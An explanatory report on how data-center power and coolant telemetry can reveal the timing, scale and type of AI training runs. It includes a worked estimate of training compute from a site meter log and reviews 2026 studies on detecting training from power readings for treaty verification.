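# How power and cooling monitoring in data centers can reveal AI workloads

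## What facility monitoring records and who receives it

A data center houses servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Meters and sensors throughout the building continuously measure conditions such as how much power each room or rack draws, how warm the coolant is, and whether a pump is running. Software automatically collects these readings, which are called facility telemetry. Engineers need them to run the building, and for that purpose it hardly matters what the servers are computing.

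Power and cooling readings reflect computing activity because a server's power draw rises and falls with its workload. The link is unusually close for AI because training a large model can occupy thousands of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips that do most AI computation) on a single job for weeks, and the accelerators draw power in step with one another. The company training the model often does not own the building. It may rent space from a landlord, use cooling equipment that the manufacturer monitors remotely, and buy electricity from a utility. Each of these organizations can hold part of the monitoring record and could infer something about the company's models from it.

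### From a sensor to someone else's screen

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta measures the power draw of a single rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers, at a 150-megawatt site with about 83,000 accelerators. A metering chip inside the rack's power supply samples voltage and current and outputs a power figure every 100 milliseconds. A small processor turns those figures into a running one-second average, which Meta's monitoring system logs every few seconds. The original 100-millisecond readings can't be recovered from the log. Meta also found that the logged figures were too high when it compared them with measurements from an oscilloscope and from sensors in the panels that feed groups of racks. It now uses the 70th percentile of each minute's readings as its best estimate.

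Many racks have another meter in the power distribution unit (PDU), the device that feeds electricity to the servers and often meters each outlet or circuit. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) describes how Brookhaven National Laboratory collects these readings. They travel over the local network, using the common device protocols SNMP and Modbus, to a data center infrastructure management (DCIM) system, which is software that combines a data center's power, cooling, space and equipment data, often down to the rack. The system stores the readings, charts them and raises alarms. At Brookhaven it also collects data from transformers, transfer switches and backup power supplies.

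In a liquid-cooled hall, cooling data usually starts at the cooling distribution unit (CDU), which moves heat from the servers' coolant loops to the building's own water or air. The CDU's controller reports to the building management system (BMS), the software and controllers that run cooling, ventilation and related equipment and record its data. These systems are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office or server IT.

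Operators have traditionally kept operational technology (OT) separate from IT, ideally with an air gap, meaning no connection between them. True air gaps are rare outside military and similar sites, according to *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) from Uptime Intelligence, the research arm of a data center advisory body. Where the gap is only nominal, staff get across it with USB drives, remote-access portals and software interfaces. Occasional file transfers are still more common than live exchange every second or minute.

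NVIDIA, the leading maker of accelerators, wants monitoring data to be live. Its *BMS Integration Companion Guide* has the building management system (BMS) publish each reading to a message broker, a server that forwards it to every program subscribed to the topic. Each reading contains only a number, a timestamp and a quality flag, and a separate metadata message explains what the number measures. In an example from the documentation for Mission Control, NVIDIA's cluster management software, the number is 37.590332 and the timestamp decodes to 20:21:53 UTC on November 7, 2024. The metadata identifies the number as the temperature in degrees Celsius of the liquid returning from rack A01. The companion guide has the BMS repeat its metadata every 100 seconds, and for power meters the metadata lists the equipment that each meter feeds. A new subscriber could therefore map the site's power distribution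 in about two minutes.

The guide tells contractors to publish nearly every type of reading that the equipment supports. NVIDIA classes 99% of this as "free data for all", for dashboards, analytics and archives whose data needs are never specified. This is nearly the opposite of data minimization, the principle of collecting, keeping and sharing no more data, in no more detail, than a purpose needs. The broker does sit among the operator's own systems, though, and access lists can restrict who subscribes.

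So far, the readings have stayed with whoever runs the building. At Meta's site, that company also uses the accelerators, but in colocation, a landlord runs the building and several customers keep their own servers there. Equinix runs more than 280 colocation data centers, and its DCIM product, Smart View, collects power draw by circuit, temperature and humidity by cabinet and cage, and equipment status. Equinix receives these readings first. *From the Cluster to the Circuit*, by two Equinix managers (Frazão and Arnaud, 2026), presents a link that passes them to Mission Control, where the teams running the AI cluster can watch them.

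Outside parties also receive monitoring data. EcoStruxure IT's *Application security* describes an on-site gateway that opens an outbound connection and sends sensor data and alarms to the equipment maker's cloud. The utility reads its own meter where the site joins the grid, and some grid operators and governments require reports. For the grid-flexibility trial in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), the cloud company Nebius gave its research partners rack meter readings at 20-second and one-minute intervals.

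### What the readings contain, and how long they last

Most of the intervals in the table are manufacturers' defaults or recommendations, and operators can change them. Sunbird makes the DCIM product Power IQ. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* describes a program that passes chip readings to monitoring software, and Schneider Electric's *Data Sampling* describes a device that collects measurements from electrical panels.

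| Level | Main quantities | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chip | Board power, total energy, chip and memory temperature, clock speeds | 30 seconds, NVIDIA's default |
| Rack, at the power supply | Power | One-second average, logged every few seconds, in the account of Ardestani and colleagues |
| Rack, at the PDU | Power, current and voltage, by outlet or for the whole unit | 5 to 10 minutes, as Sunbird recommends for large fleets |
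| Rack coolant loop and CDU | Supply and return temperature, flow, pressure, valve position, coolant leaks | 1 to 2 seconds, the optimum for NVIDIA |
| Electrical panel | Power, current, voltage, power factor | 10 minutes in a typical Schneider Electric configuration |
| Building and site | Total power, cooling power, state of chillers, pumps, batteries and generators | One minute for cooling power at Meta, per Ardestani and colleagues |

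These figures do not agree well. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats updates more than once a minute as typical for rack power meters, and Sunbird itself lets customers poll as often as every 15 seconds. The discrepancy is probably due to load, since one meter can report quickly but a server polling a thousand or more PDUs, each with dozens of outlets, cannot keep up. Some PDUs get around this by storing a reading every minute and sending an hour's worth at once.

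Retention varies just as much. Power IQ keeps raw readings for two hours by default, then summarizes them and deletes the originals, though operators can save up to eight days of raw readings in daily files. Fujitsu's *ServerView Resource Coordinator VE Setup Guide* describes an older product that keeps its most detailed readings for a month by default, daily values for a year and monthly values for five years. Schneider Electric's panel device can hold about a month of readings while it waits for a connection to the cloud. Detailed readings are generally deleted first, while summaries showing the broad pattern of the load can remain for years. A deletion setting applies only to the copy in that product, so anyone who already received the readings can keep them for as long as they like.

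Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of how a site's power splits between computing and everything else, is total facility power divided by the power used by the computing equipment. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that computing accounts for as much as 90% of a site's load, which corresponds to a PUE of about 1.11. The closer PUE is to 1, the closer the utility's meter reading is to the power used by computing. But PUE changes with the weather, because chillers and fans work harder in summer.

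Someone with access to the coolant readings of a liquid-cooled rack can estimate most of its power draw without access to its power meter. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists coolant supply and return temperatures and flow rates among the standard measurements, along with the water a site takes in to replace what it loses. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and the heat a coolant loop carries away equals the flow rate times the temperature rise times the liquid's heat capacity. One liter of water a minute that warms by 10 °C removes about 0.7 kilowatts.

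### Why operators collect so much

Billing is the plainest reason. A landlord that charges tenants for electricity needs a meter on their circuits.

Finding spare capacity is probably the most valuable use of power monitoring. When Meta planned its cluster, it assumed a limit of 960 watts per accelerator, 80% of the chip's maximum. After measuring what the racks drew, it raised the limit to 1,020 watts and gained 2 to 3% in performance. Across 83,000 accelerators, that is equivalent to adding roughly 2,000 chips. Running this close to the limit requires fast data because circuit breakers allow little time to respond to an overload. One of Meta's panels can tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes, but at 40% it trips in 60 seconds. The software that throttles the accelerators therefore records power every second and acts on a seven-second average.

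Operators also use monitoring to diagnose faults. Meta logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model, Frazão and Arnaud note, or nearly eight a day. When one server drops out of a training job, thousands of others sit idle until the job recovers, so operators want to know immediately whether a bad chip, an overloaded circuit or warm coolant was the cause. Frazão and Arnaud argue that AI outages tend to start in the gap between the people who monitor the servers and the people who monitor the building. They sell a product that closes this gap, but the physical argument is sound. An AI rack may draw up to 200 kilowatts, compared with the 10 to 20 that traditional data centers provided for. Air cannot remove that much heat, so the racks need liquid cooling, which can leak, and a single coolant distribution unit (CDU) may serve an entire cluster.

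Higher density also gives cooling less time to respond. In March 2026 the control-software company Phaidra ran a pilot with CoreWeave, NVIDIA and Applied Digital in which software used the racks' power readings to send coolant before the heat built up. Uptime Intelligence reports that the response time fell from 3–5 minutes to under 10 seconds, and that temperature spikes fell by 75 to 80%. This kind of control requires a continuous flow of detailed power data out of the rack, and in this pilot some of the data went to a cloud service. The industry seems to be moving toward live sharing, but many sites don't do it yet, and Uptime Intelligence expects most operators to resist merging the two kinds of data until the security problems are resolved.

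### Training, inference and a cycle of about one second

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The two use much the same hardware but load it differently.

In a large training run, each accelerator processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The accelerators then exchange results so that they all apply the same update, and start on the next batch. Calculating takes close to full power, and exchanging results takes less. Because every accelerator has to wait for the slowest, they all switch between the two at nearly the same moment. This iteration cycle makes the power of the whole run rise and fall about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulate it with a model that other researchers built to study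 grid stability. In their simulation, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, calculation fills 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

Those figures are simulated, but Ardestani and colleagues report that real power swings add up across Meta's data center and can threaten grid stability. Meta wrote software that gives idle accelerators dummy work to fill the dips in power. It considered using power readings to trigger the software but found its monitoring too slow to follow the swings, so the software now runs all the time.

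Unlike training, inference does not produce power swings that repeat at a steady rate. Serving software adds and removes requests at every step, which changes the amount of work per step, and new prompts arrive at random. Power can still fluctuate a great deal. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, who deliberately made inference noisy, it varies more than training power does at these speeds.

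Whether a power record shows the cycle of calculation and communication depends partly on the meter's averaging window, the period over which it averages power to produce one reading. If the cycle and the window both last exactly one second, every window covers one full cycle, wherever it begins, so all the readings are the same and the cycle doesn't appear in the record. With the same window, about a tenth of the power swing remains at 0.9 cycles per second, and nearly two-thirds remains at one cycle every two seconds. A five-minute window averages some 300 one-second iterations into one reading.

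The other property is the sampling rate, the number of readings per second, in hertz (Hz). A meter has to take more than two readings per cycle to show the cycle correctly. If a cycle repeats 0.9 times a second and the meter takes one instantaneous reading each second, each reading falls a tenth of a cycle earlier in the cycle than the one before. The chart then shows a false, slow wave that repeats every ten seconds, much as a wheel on film can seem to turn slowly backward.

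The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. None of the logging intervals in the table is that short. Meta's power supplies take ten raw readings a second internally, but these are immediately averaged over one second. The beat is therefore present inside the rack, but ordinary monitoring mostly averages it out before the data is stored. This is a side effect of how engineers chose to smooth the data, and a faster meter would preserve the beat.

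### Timing, scale and type

None of these readings contains model weights, training data or anything that a user typed. A rack's power reading, for example, is just a number of kilowatts. At the chip level, NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* includes a count of bytes sent over the server's internal connections, but the exporter doesn't record what those bytes contain. The closest it gets to recording content is an option, off by default, that labels each reading with the software job using the chip. The readings can still reveal three kinds of information about the work, and each kind requires very different data.

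Very coarse power readings can reveal a run's timing, meaning when it starts, pauses and ends. Latif and colleagues measured a server with eight accelerators that drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model for eight hours. They took one reading a minute, which shows when the run started and ended to within about a minute. Readings every ten minutes would show this to within ten minutes, and the difference would not matter to an outsider for most purposes.

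Estimating scale, or how many accelerators the work occupies, depends mainly on knowing what the meter covers and how much power each accelerator takes. The length of the averaging window matters little. Power per accelerator can vary even when the model and hardware stay the same. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same server, changing only the number of images per batch, and median power went from 4.68 to 6.26 kilowatts.

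Workload type is whether the accelerators are training a model, serving one or doing something else. It is the hardest fact to extract because the clearest evidence is the iteration cycle, which few stored records preserve. Records with infrequent readings may still offer hints, since a load that stays flat for weeks looks different from one that follows users' waking hours, though a flat load proves little by itself.

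A lab has commercial reasons to keep this monitoring data private. Latif and colleagues observe that as AI became a product, details of hardware operation became a possible competitive advantage, and companies began to release less about their energy use. A rival who knows when a large training run began and how big it is can guess when the new model will appear and how much of an advance it is meant to be. Kimpson and colleagues, by contrast, want an outside inspector to be able to detect training with a meter that the operator does not control, to check whether labs are keeping to agreements on AI.

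## From a building's power log to the size of a training run: a worked example

Estimating the size of a training run from a power log takes only multiplication and division. In this invented example, a data center's site meter reports average power every 15 minutes. One day the readings rise by 48 megawatts, stay at that level for 70 days, and then fall back. An outsider with the log, perhaps someone at the utility, wants to know how much computing took place.

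### From megawatts to operations

Some of the 48 megawatts runs chillers, pumps and fans. Dividing by a PUE of 1.2 leaves 40 megawatts for the computing equipment. Suppose the accelerators are NVIDIA GB200s, which come in racks of 72. Each draws about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the power for everything else in the rack, so 40 megawatts can power about 22,000 of them.

A GB200 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second at its peak. Training never reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilization, and 35% is a reasonable first guess. Seventy days is about 6 million seconds. Multiplying the number of accelerators by the time, the peak speed and the utilization gives about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. For comparison, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies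 to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

This total depends on the energy used, about 81 gigawatt-hours at the meter and 67 in the computing equipment, and on how many operations the hardware performs per joule. The number of accelerators cancels out. Fifteen-minute averages are too coarse to show the training cycle, but they are fine enough to time a 70-day plateau.

### Checking the hardware figures

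NVIDIA lists 360 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for a GB200 rack working with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for quoting training speed. Divided among 72 accelerators, that is 5 × 10¹⁵ each, twice the figure used above, because NVIDIA normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that helps only when many of the numbers are zero. Anyone who misses the footnote about this will estimate a training run at twice its actual size. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research institute estimates the size of data centers, halves such figures, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists 2.5 × 10¹⁵ directly.

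The 1.8 kilowatts is less certain. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives 1.2 kilowatts for the chip alone and 1.87 with its share of the host processors, network cards and cooling. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* specifies a supply of 1.2 megawatts for eight racks, or 2.1 kilowatts per accelerator. That is a design maximum, and real loads tend to stay below it. The server that Latif and colleagues measured was rated at 10.2 kilowatts but never drew more than about 8.5, even in a stress test. A range of 1.6 to 2.1 kilowatts seems fair.

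The utilization figure also has to match the number format used for the peak speed. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, for which the GB200's peak is 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1.05 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on each GB200 while training DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. That is 42% of the 16-bit peak or 21% of the 8-bit peak, and multiplying either peak by its own utilization gives the same total. An analyst who combines the 8-bit peak with a utilization typical of 16-bit work gets twice the correct total.

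### Trying the method on published runs

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, can be used to test the first half of the calculation, from energy to hardware. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the main training phase of the 32-billion-parameter version at about 1.05 million hours on NVIDIA H100 accelerators and 1,423 megawatt-hours of data center energy, with a PUE of 1.2. An outsider who had only the energy figure and the PUE could divide the first by the second to get 1,186 megawatt-hours for the computing equipment. The eight-H100 server in the Brookhaven measurements drew 0.99 kilowatts per accelerator while training a language model, and Epoch AI adds 14% for equipment outside the servers, bringing the total to 1.13 kilowatts per accelerator. Dividing 1,186 megawatt-hours by 1.13 kilowatts gives 1.05 million accelerator-hours, which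 matches the reported figure.

That match overstates the method's accuracy. Morrison and colleagues measured power only at the chips, then multiplied by an assumed 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment. So the test doesn't use a real site meter, and it assumes the PUE. It does show that measuring at the server and measuring at the chip give nearly the same power per H100.

The second half of the method, from hardware to operations, is less accurate. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open model with 70 billion parameters, puts its training at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, and estimates that a realistic run would take 4,096 accelerators about 90 days. The report also gives an energy figure of 5 gigawatt-hours, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that this was calculated by multiplying accelerator-hours by an assumed 560 watts. It can't be used to test the method, because dividing it by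 560 watts only returns the same hours. Using the number of accelerators and the length of the run instead, with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second per accelerator and 35% utilization, the method gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 64% too high.

The run's real utilization over those 90 days would be about 21%. Over the 6 million accelerator-hours that the Apertus team counted for the main run, which exclude failures and downtime, it is about 32%. Much of the error therefore comes from periods when the model made no progress but the power log still showed the run as active. Short stalls don't show up in a 15-minute average, and even a longer one may not bring power down to zero.

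The result is nearly the same for a smaller European model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training took 250,000 accelerator-hours, mostly on NVIDIA's older A100, and 5.7 × 10²² operations. An estimate that assumes 35% utilization is about 70% too high, because actual utilization averaged 21% and peaked at 31%.

Large labs probably do better. Meta's Llama 3.1, a now dated model from 2024, reached 38 to 43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). The 42% on GB200s comes from a benchmark that forced work to spread evenly across the model, which a real run can't count on. So 35% is plausible for an experienced lab but high for a newcomer. Knowing who is using the building may improve the estimate more than a better meter would.

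### How far the answer can move

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Assumption | Starting value | Values tried | Operations, in units of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.4 to 1.09 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Power per accelerator | 1.8 kW | 2.1 to 1.6 kW | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| State of the accelerators before the run | Off | Off or idling | 1.2 or 1.5 |
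| Utilization | 35% | 20 to 45% | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Chip, at its 16-bit peak | GB200 | H100 or Rubin | 0.7 or 1.4 |

The PUE values range from Google's average for 2025 to the figure that Epoch AI assumes for sites outside the largest cloud companies. Even a PUE measured on site may be wrong for the weeks in question. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) found values of 1.35 to 1.41 during its test runs, and estimates that the facility's share of the energy used for identical work can vary by as much as a quarter depending on when the work is done.

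The idling row covers the case where the accelerators were already on but idle before the run. The server that Latif and colleagues measured drew about 23% as much power when idle as it did in training. In this case, the 48-megawatt rise would be only the remaining 77% of what the accelerators and their cooling drew during the run, and the site would have about 29,000 accelerators. A high reading before the rise would be a sign of idling, though other tenants or other work could also explain it.

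If all of these assumptions except the chip were wrong in the same direction, the total could be as low as 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations or as high as 2.4 × 10²⁶. That is unlikely, and if the errors are independent, a range of about 0.6 to 1.8 × 10²⁶ is more realistic. The log therefore shows that the run was very large, but not whether it crossed the 10²⁶ threshold in the old executive order.

If the chip is unknown, the range widens to roughly 0.3 to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. For its newest generation, Rubin, NVIDIA plans on 40,000 accelerators in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts each, with a 16-bit peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the computing load in the example would correspond to 16,000 accelerators. The total for a 16-bit run changes little, because a chip that draws more power also computes faster. But Rubin's 8-bit peak is more than four times its 16-bit peak,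 and a run that reached only 15% of the 8-bit peak would total about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Operators can also increasingly choose how much power each accelerator uses. NVIDIA projects that its power-management software, combined with planning of the site's power supply, can fit up to 40% more Rubin accelerators into the same power budget.

### Coolant as a second power meter

Someone with the cooling records can calculate the 40 megawatts without the electricity meter by multiplying the water's flow rate, temperature rise and heat capacity (about 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius). In the example, if the water warmed by 10 °C in the racks, the cooling log would show a flow of about 960 kilograms per second.

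The accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on the temperature measurements. When the water warms by 10 °C, an error of 0.5 °C in the difference between supply and return temperatures shifts the estimate by 5%. If the operator pumps twice as much water and lets it warm by only 5 °C, the same error shifts the estimate by 10%.

The estimate also depends on which cooling loop the readings come from. According to NVIDIA's SuperPOD documentation, a GB200 rack gives up heat to both liquid and air, so readings from its liquid loop alone understate its power. If a tenth of the heat left by air, the liquid loops would account for only 36 of the 40 megawatts. Readings from the building's main loop may instead overstate the racks' power by including heat from power supplies and lighting.

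Epoch AI has used the same physics on a Google building in Omaha. A permit document lists the nominal flow of its cooling towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. An industry rule of thumb, which in effect assumes the water warms by 10 °F, converts this to about 212 megawatts of heat. Epoch AI's own model estimated 210.5 megawatts from the number and size of the fans in a satellite image. Both figures are estimates of the towers' capacity, and the live flow and temperature readings in a building management system (BMS) would show how much heat the towers are removing now.

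Someone with both records can compare the site meter with the heat from the racks to calculate a rough PUE for those weeks instead of assuming one. This narrows the full range only slightly, from 0.5–2.4 × 10²⁶ to 0.6–2.2 × 10²⁶, because neither record contains the utilization.

### What a total leaves out

Even an exact count of training operations would reveal little about the model. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. It gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Apertus, close to the published figure. By this rule, 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations could train either a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens or one with 200 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those. Beam, an open model described in the *Beam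 Model Technical Report* (2026), has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion for each token.

The total also doesn't show that the plateau was a single run. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the computing behind Olmo 3 went to experiments, failed runs and other development work, and only 18% to the final models. A lab that queues hundreds of experiments back to back could keep a building at 48 extra megawatts for 70 days without producing anything it meant to release. The energy record also doesn't distinguish AI training from other work on the same accelerators, such as weather modeling or drug discovery.

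It is even harder to tell whether the load was training or inference, because some training consists mostly of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Generating attempts took 87% of the energy used to train the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model after its training split off from the standard version's. Morrison and colleagues describe that work as functionally identical to serving a model at scale. The accelerators that adjusted the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time and drew 130 to 220 watts each, compared with about 600 watts for those generating text. Dividing such a load by a standard power per accelerator would therefore undercount the accelerators.

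Reinforcement learning is no longer a small addition at the end of training. Beam's ran on 10,500 accelerators for four weeks and produced over 100 million attempts. At 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, it would draw a constant load of about 19 megawatts, which a site meter could not distinguish from four weeks of steady customer traffic.

All of this assumes that the operator isn't trying to mislead anyone, which an inspector checking compliance with a treaty can't assume. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy per operation on an A100 varies about 25-fold with the number format and the data. They conclude that total energy alone limits hidden computation only weakly. Even an inspector who has also confirmed the number format of the declared work could miss hidden work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity, and their worst-case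 bound is 116%, because hidden work can use a faster format. They tested one model of chip, now several years old, and leave open how the result scales to a whole building. A rival reading a leaked log has an easier task, since the operator probably hasn't disguised the load.

### Permits and satellite images

Outsiders can estimate some of this without the power log, because a large data center is visible in satellite images and its builders file public permits. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units in these images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the power of the computing equipment. It also uses air-quality permits, which list the backup generators. To guess which chips are installed, it looks at which chip models the company owns and assumes that they go into service one quarter after sale. Six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene,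 Texas, fell between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

On size alone, the objection is largely right. Epoch AI says its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The power log in the example, with an uncertain PUE, does somewhat better, giving 34 to 44 megawatts, or within a factor of about 1.2. But utilization remains the largest source of error, and it affects both methods equally. Permits also show plans years before there is any load to measure.

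The public method works best on the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%, and says that data centers under 100 megawatts are easier to miss. The invented site could well be one of them. Some buildings, such as those that follow Amazon's standard design, are hard to assess because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. Visible equipment can also be misidentified. Epoch AI first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

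The larger gap is between capacity and use. A run that added 48 megawatts would occupy about a third of one building at Abilene, and the fans, generators and substation would look the same with or without it. Epoch AI notes that the sites in its database may be used for experiments, training or deployment, and it often can't tell which company is using a building or how much of it. A meter on one tenant's circuits would show how much power that tenant is using, and when.

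Monitoring data centers from outside may improve. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has begun operating, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that several organizations want to follow operation as well as construction from space. But an image records one moment, while the site meter in the example takes 6,720 readings over the 70 days. If the run had failed in its fifth week and taken two days to restart, 192 of those readings would show the interruption.

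## Three experiments on recognizing AI training from power readings

A site's energy use over 70 days doesn't show whether its accelerators were training a model or answering users' requests. Three studies from 2026 looked for the difference in more frequent measurements, taken at different distances from the chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter on a whole site. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that accelerators take of themselves once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a single accelerator's power cable.

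All three teams wrote for inspectors who would verify that companies keep to agreements on AI training. Such inspectors could choose their own meter, while a landlord or utility must rely on the readings it already collects. Each team reports a success rate of at least 96%, but the teams tested different tasks on different data, and none used readings from the meter of a working data center.

### A simulated site meter

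Kimpson and colleagues had no power record from a real AI data center, so they generated records with a model. The part that simulates training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studies whether AI data centers could set off oscillations across a power grid. Ko and Zhu based the timing and depth of the simulated workload's two phases, computing and communicating, on published profiling of accelerators and on reports of grid oscillations near one cycle per second. They had no measurements from the newest data centers, because operators haven't published any.

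In the model, an iteration lasts T = 1 / (f × (1 + ξ)) seconds, where f is the run's usual number of iterations per second and ξ is a random error, typically about 0.1, that changes with every iteration. These errors average out, so the rate stays centered on f. Real runs are less regular, because a single overheating chip or congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also let f drift slowly.

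Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own model of inference, which Ko and Zhu had left out. It combines a steady base load, random fluctuations spread over 0.1 to 4 cycles per second, and short pulses when prompts arrive. The simulated site also runs several jobs at once, with one large training run accounting for 90% of the peak computing power and eight small training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) jobs sharing the rest. In the comparison records, inference replaces the large run and the small jobs stay, so the detector has to find one strong cycle among several weak ones.

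The detector takes five minutes of readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, each long enough to hold 8 to 24 iterations. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The result is a spectrogram, a chart with time on one axis and frequency on the other. A perfectly regular run would appear as a straight bright line, and a drifting run as a line that wanders up and down.

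A technique called Viterbi tracking, which Kimpson and colleagues borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, then searches for the line. It picks one frequency in each frame and joins them into a path. The score of a path is:

V = (1/36) × [sum over all frames of ln(strength at the chosen frequency ÷ median strength in that frame) − total number of frequency steps moved]

The detector keeps the path with the highest score. Dividing by the median stops a general rise in power from counting as a line. The penalty for moving lets the path follow a bright line as it drifts, but lowers the score of a path that jumps between unrelated bright spots. Even a record with no training in it has a best path, so the score has to be compared with a threshold. In one inference example, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 that only 1% of the comparison records exceed.

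Kimpson and colleagues scored 200 records of each kind at every level of drift. The tracker found every training run when the rate typically wandered by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% of them when it wandered by 1.5. Much of this result comes from following the rate as it changes. A simpler detector that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% when the rate wandered by 0.1 and 23% at 0.4.

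### How fast the meter has to be

Those results assume a meter that takes 20 instantaneous readings a second. Detection held up at two readings a second, fell to 33% at one, and was no better than chance at one every two seconds. At 20 readings a second, the tracker still found 94% of runs when each reading was a half-second average, but only 32% when each was a one-second average. The detector therefore needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

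With one power reading a second, the tracker still detects a third of runs, and which ones it detects probably depends on how fast their power cycles repeat. A cycle that repeats 0.5 to 0.7 or 1.3 to 1.5 times a second produces a false cycle that repeats 0.3 to 0.5 times a second, which is still inside the band that the tracker searches. Those speeds make up 40% of the simulated range. At most other speeds, the false cycle falls outside the band, and watching for longer would probably help little.

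Even the figure of two readings a second depends on false cycles, because half of the simulated runs cycle more than once a second. Some meters prevent false cycles by filtering out fast changes before sampling. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

These thresholds are reliable only to the extent that the model describes real training. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100, the training cycle changed its power by only about 0.4%, compared with 30% in the simulation. They attribute the gap to the missing communication phase, since a single accelerator has no others to wait for. That explanation is plausible, but the 30% figure still depends on other people's measurements.

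Published descriptions of the cycle's shape also disagree. In *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), power drops almost to idle while accelerators communicate. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a brief spike. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes three patterns: short dips, bursts separated by idle gaps, and a sustained square wave. These differences matter less for the tracker because it needs a repeating pattern but assumes little about its shape.

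The speed of the training cycle matters more. Chaudhary and colleagues simulate training at 0.3 iterations a second, below the range that Kimpson and colleagues tested. At that speed, a one-second average would preserve about 86% of the power swing, and one reading a second would be enough to show it. The minimum specification therefore applies to runs that cycle about once a second, and slower runs would be visible in less frequent readings.

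### Readings from inside the accelerator

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on real GPUs, covering nine NVIDIA models from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center accelerator. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 ran inference, and 185 did something else, such as scientific simulation, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. They collected nine readings from each chip every second: power, temperature, how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server.

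The classifier summarizes each 30-second window of readings in 166 numbers, such as average power, how much the power varies, and how closely the readings resemble those from a few seconds earlier. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (here, 400) built from labeled examples. It correctly labeled 98.2% of the windows as training or not. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and mislabeled 3.1% of the others as training.

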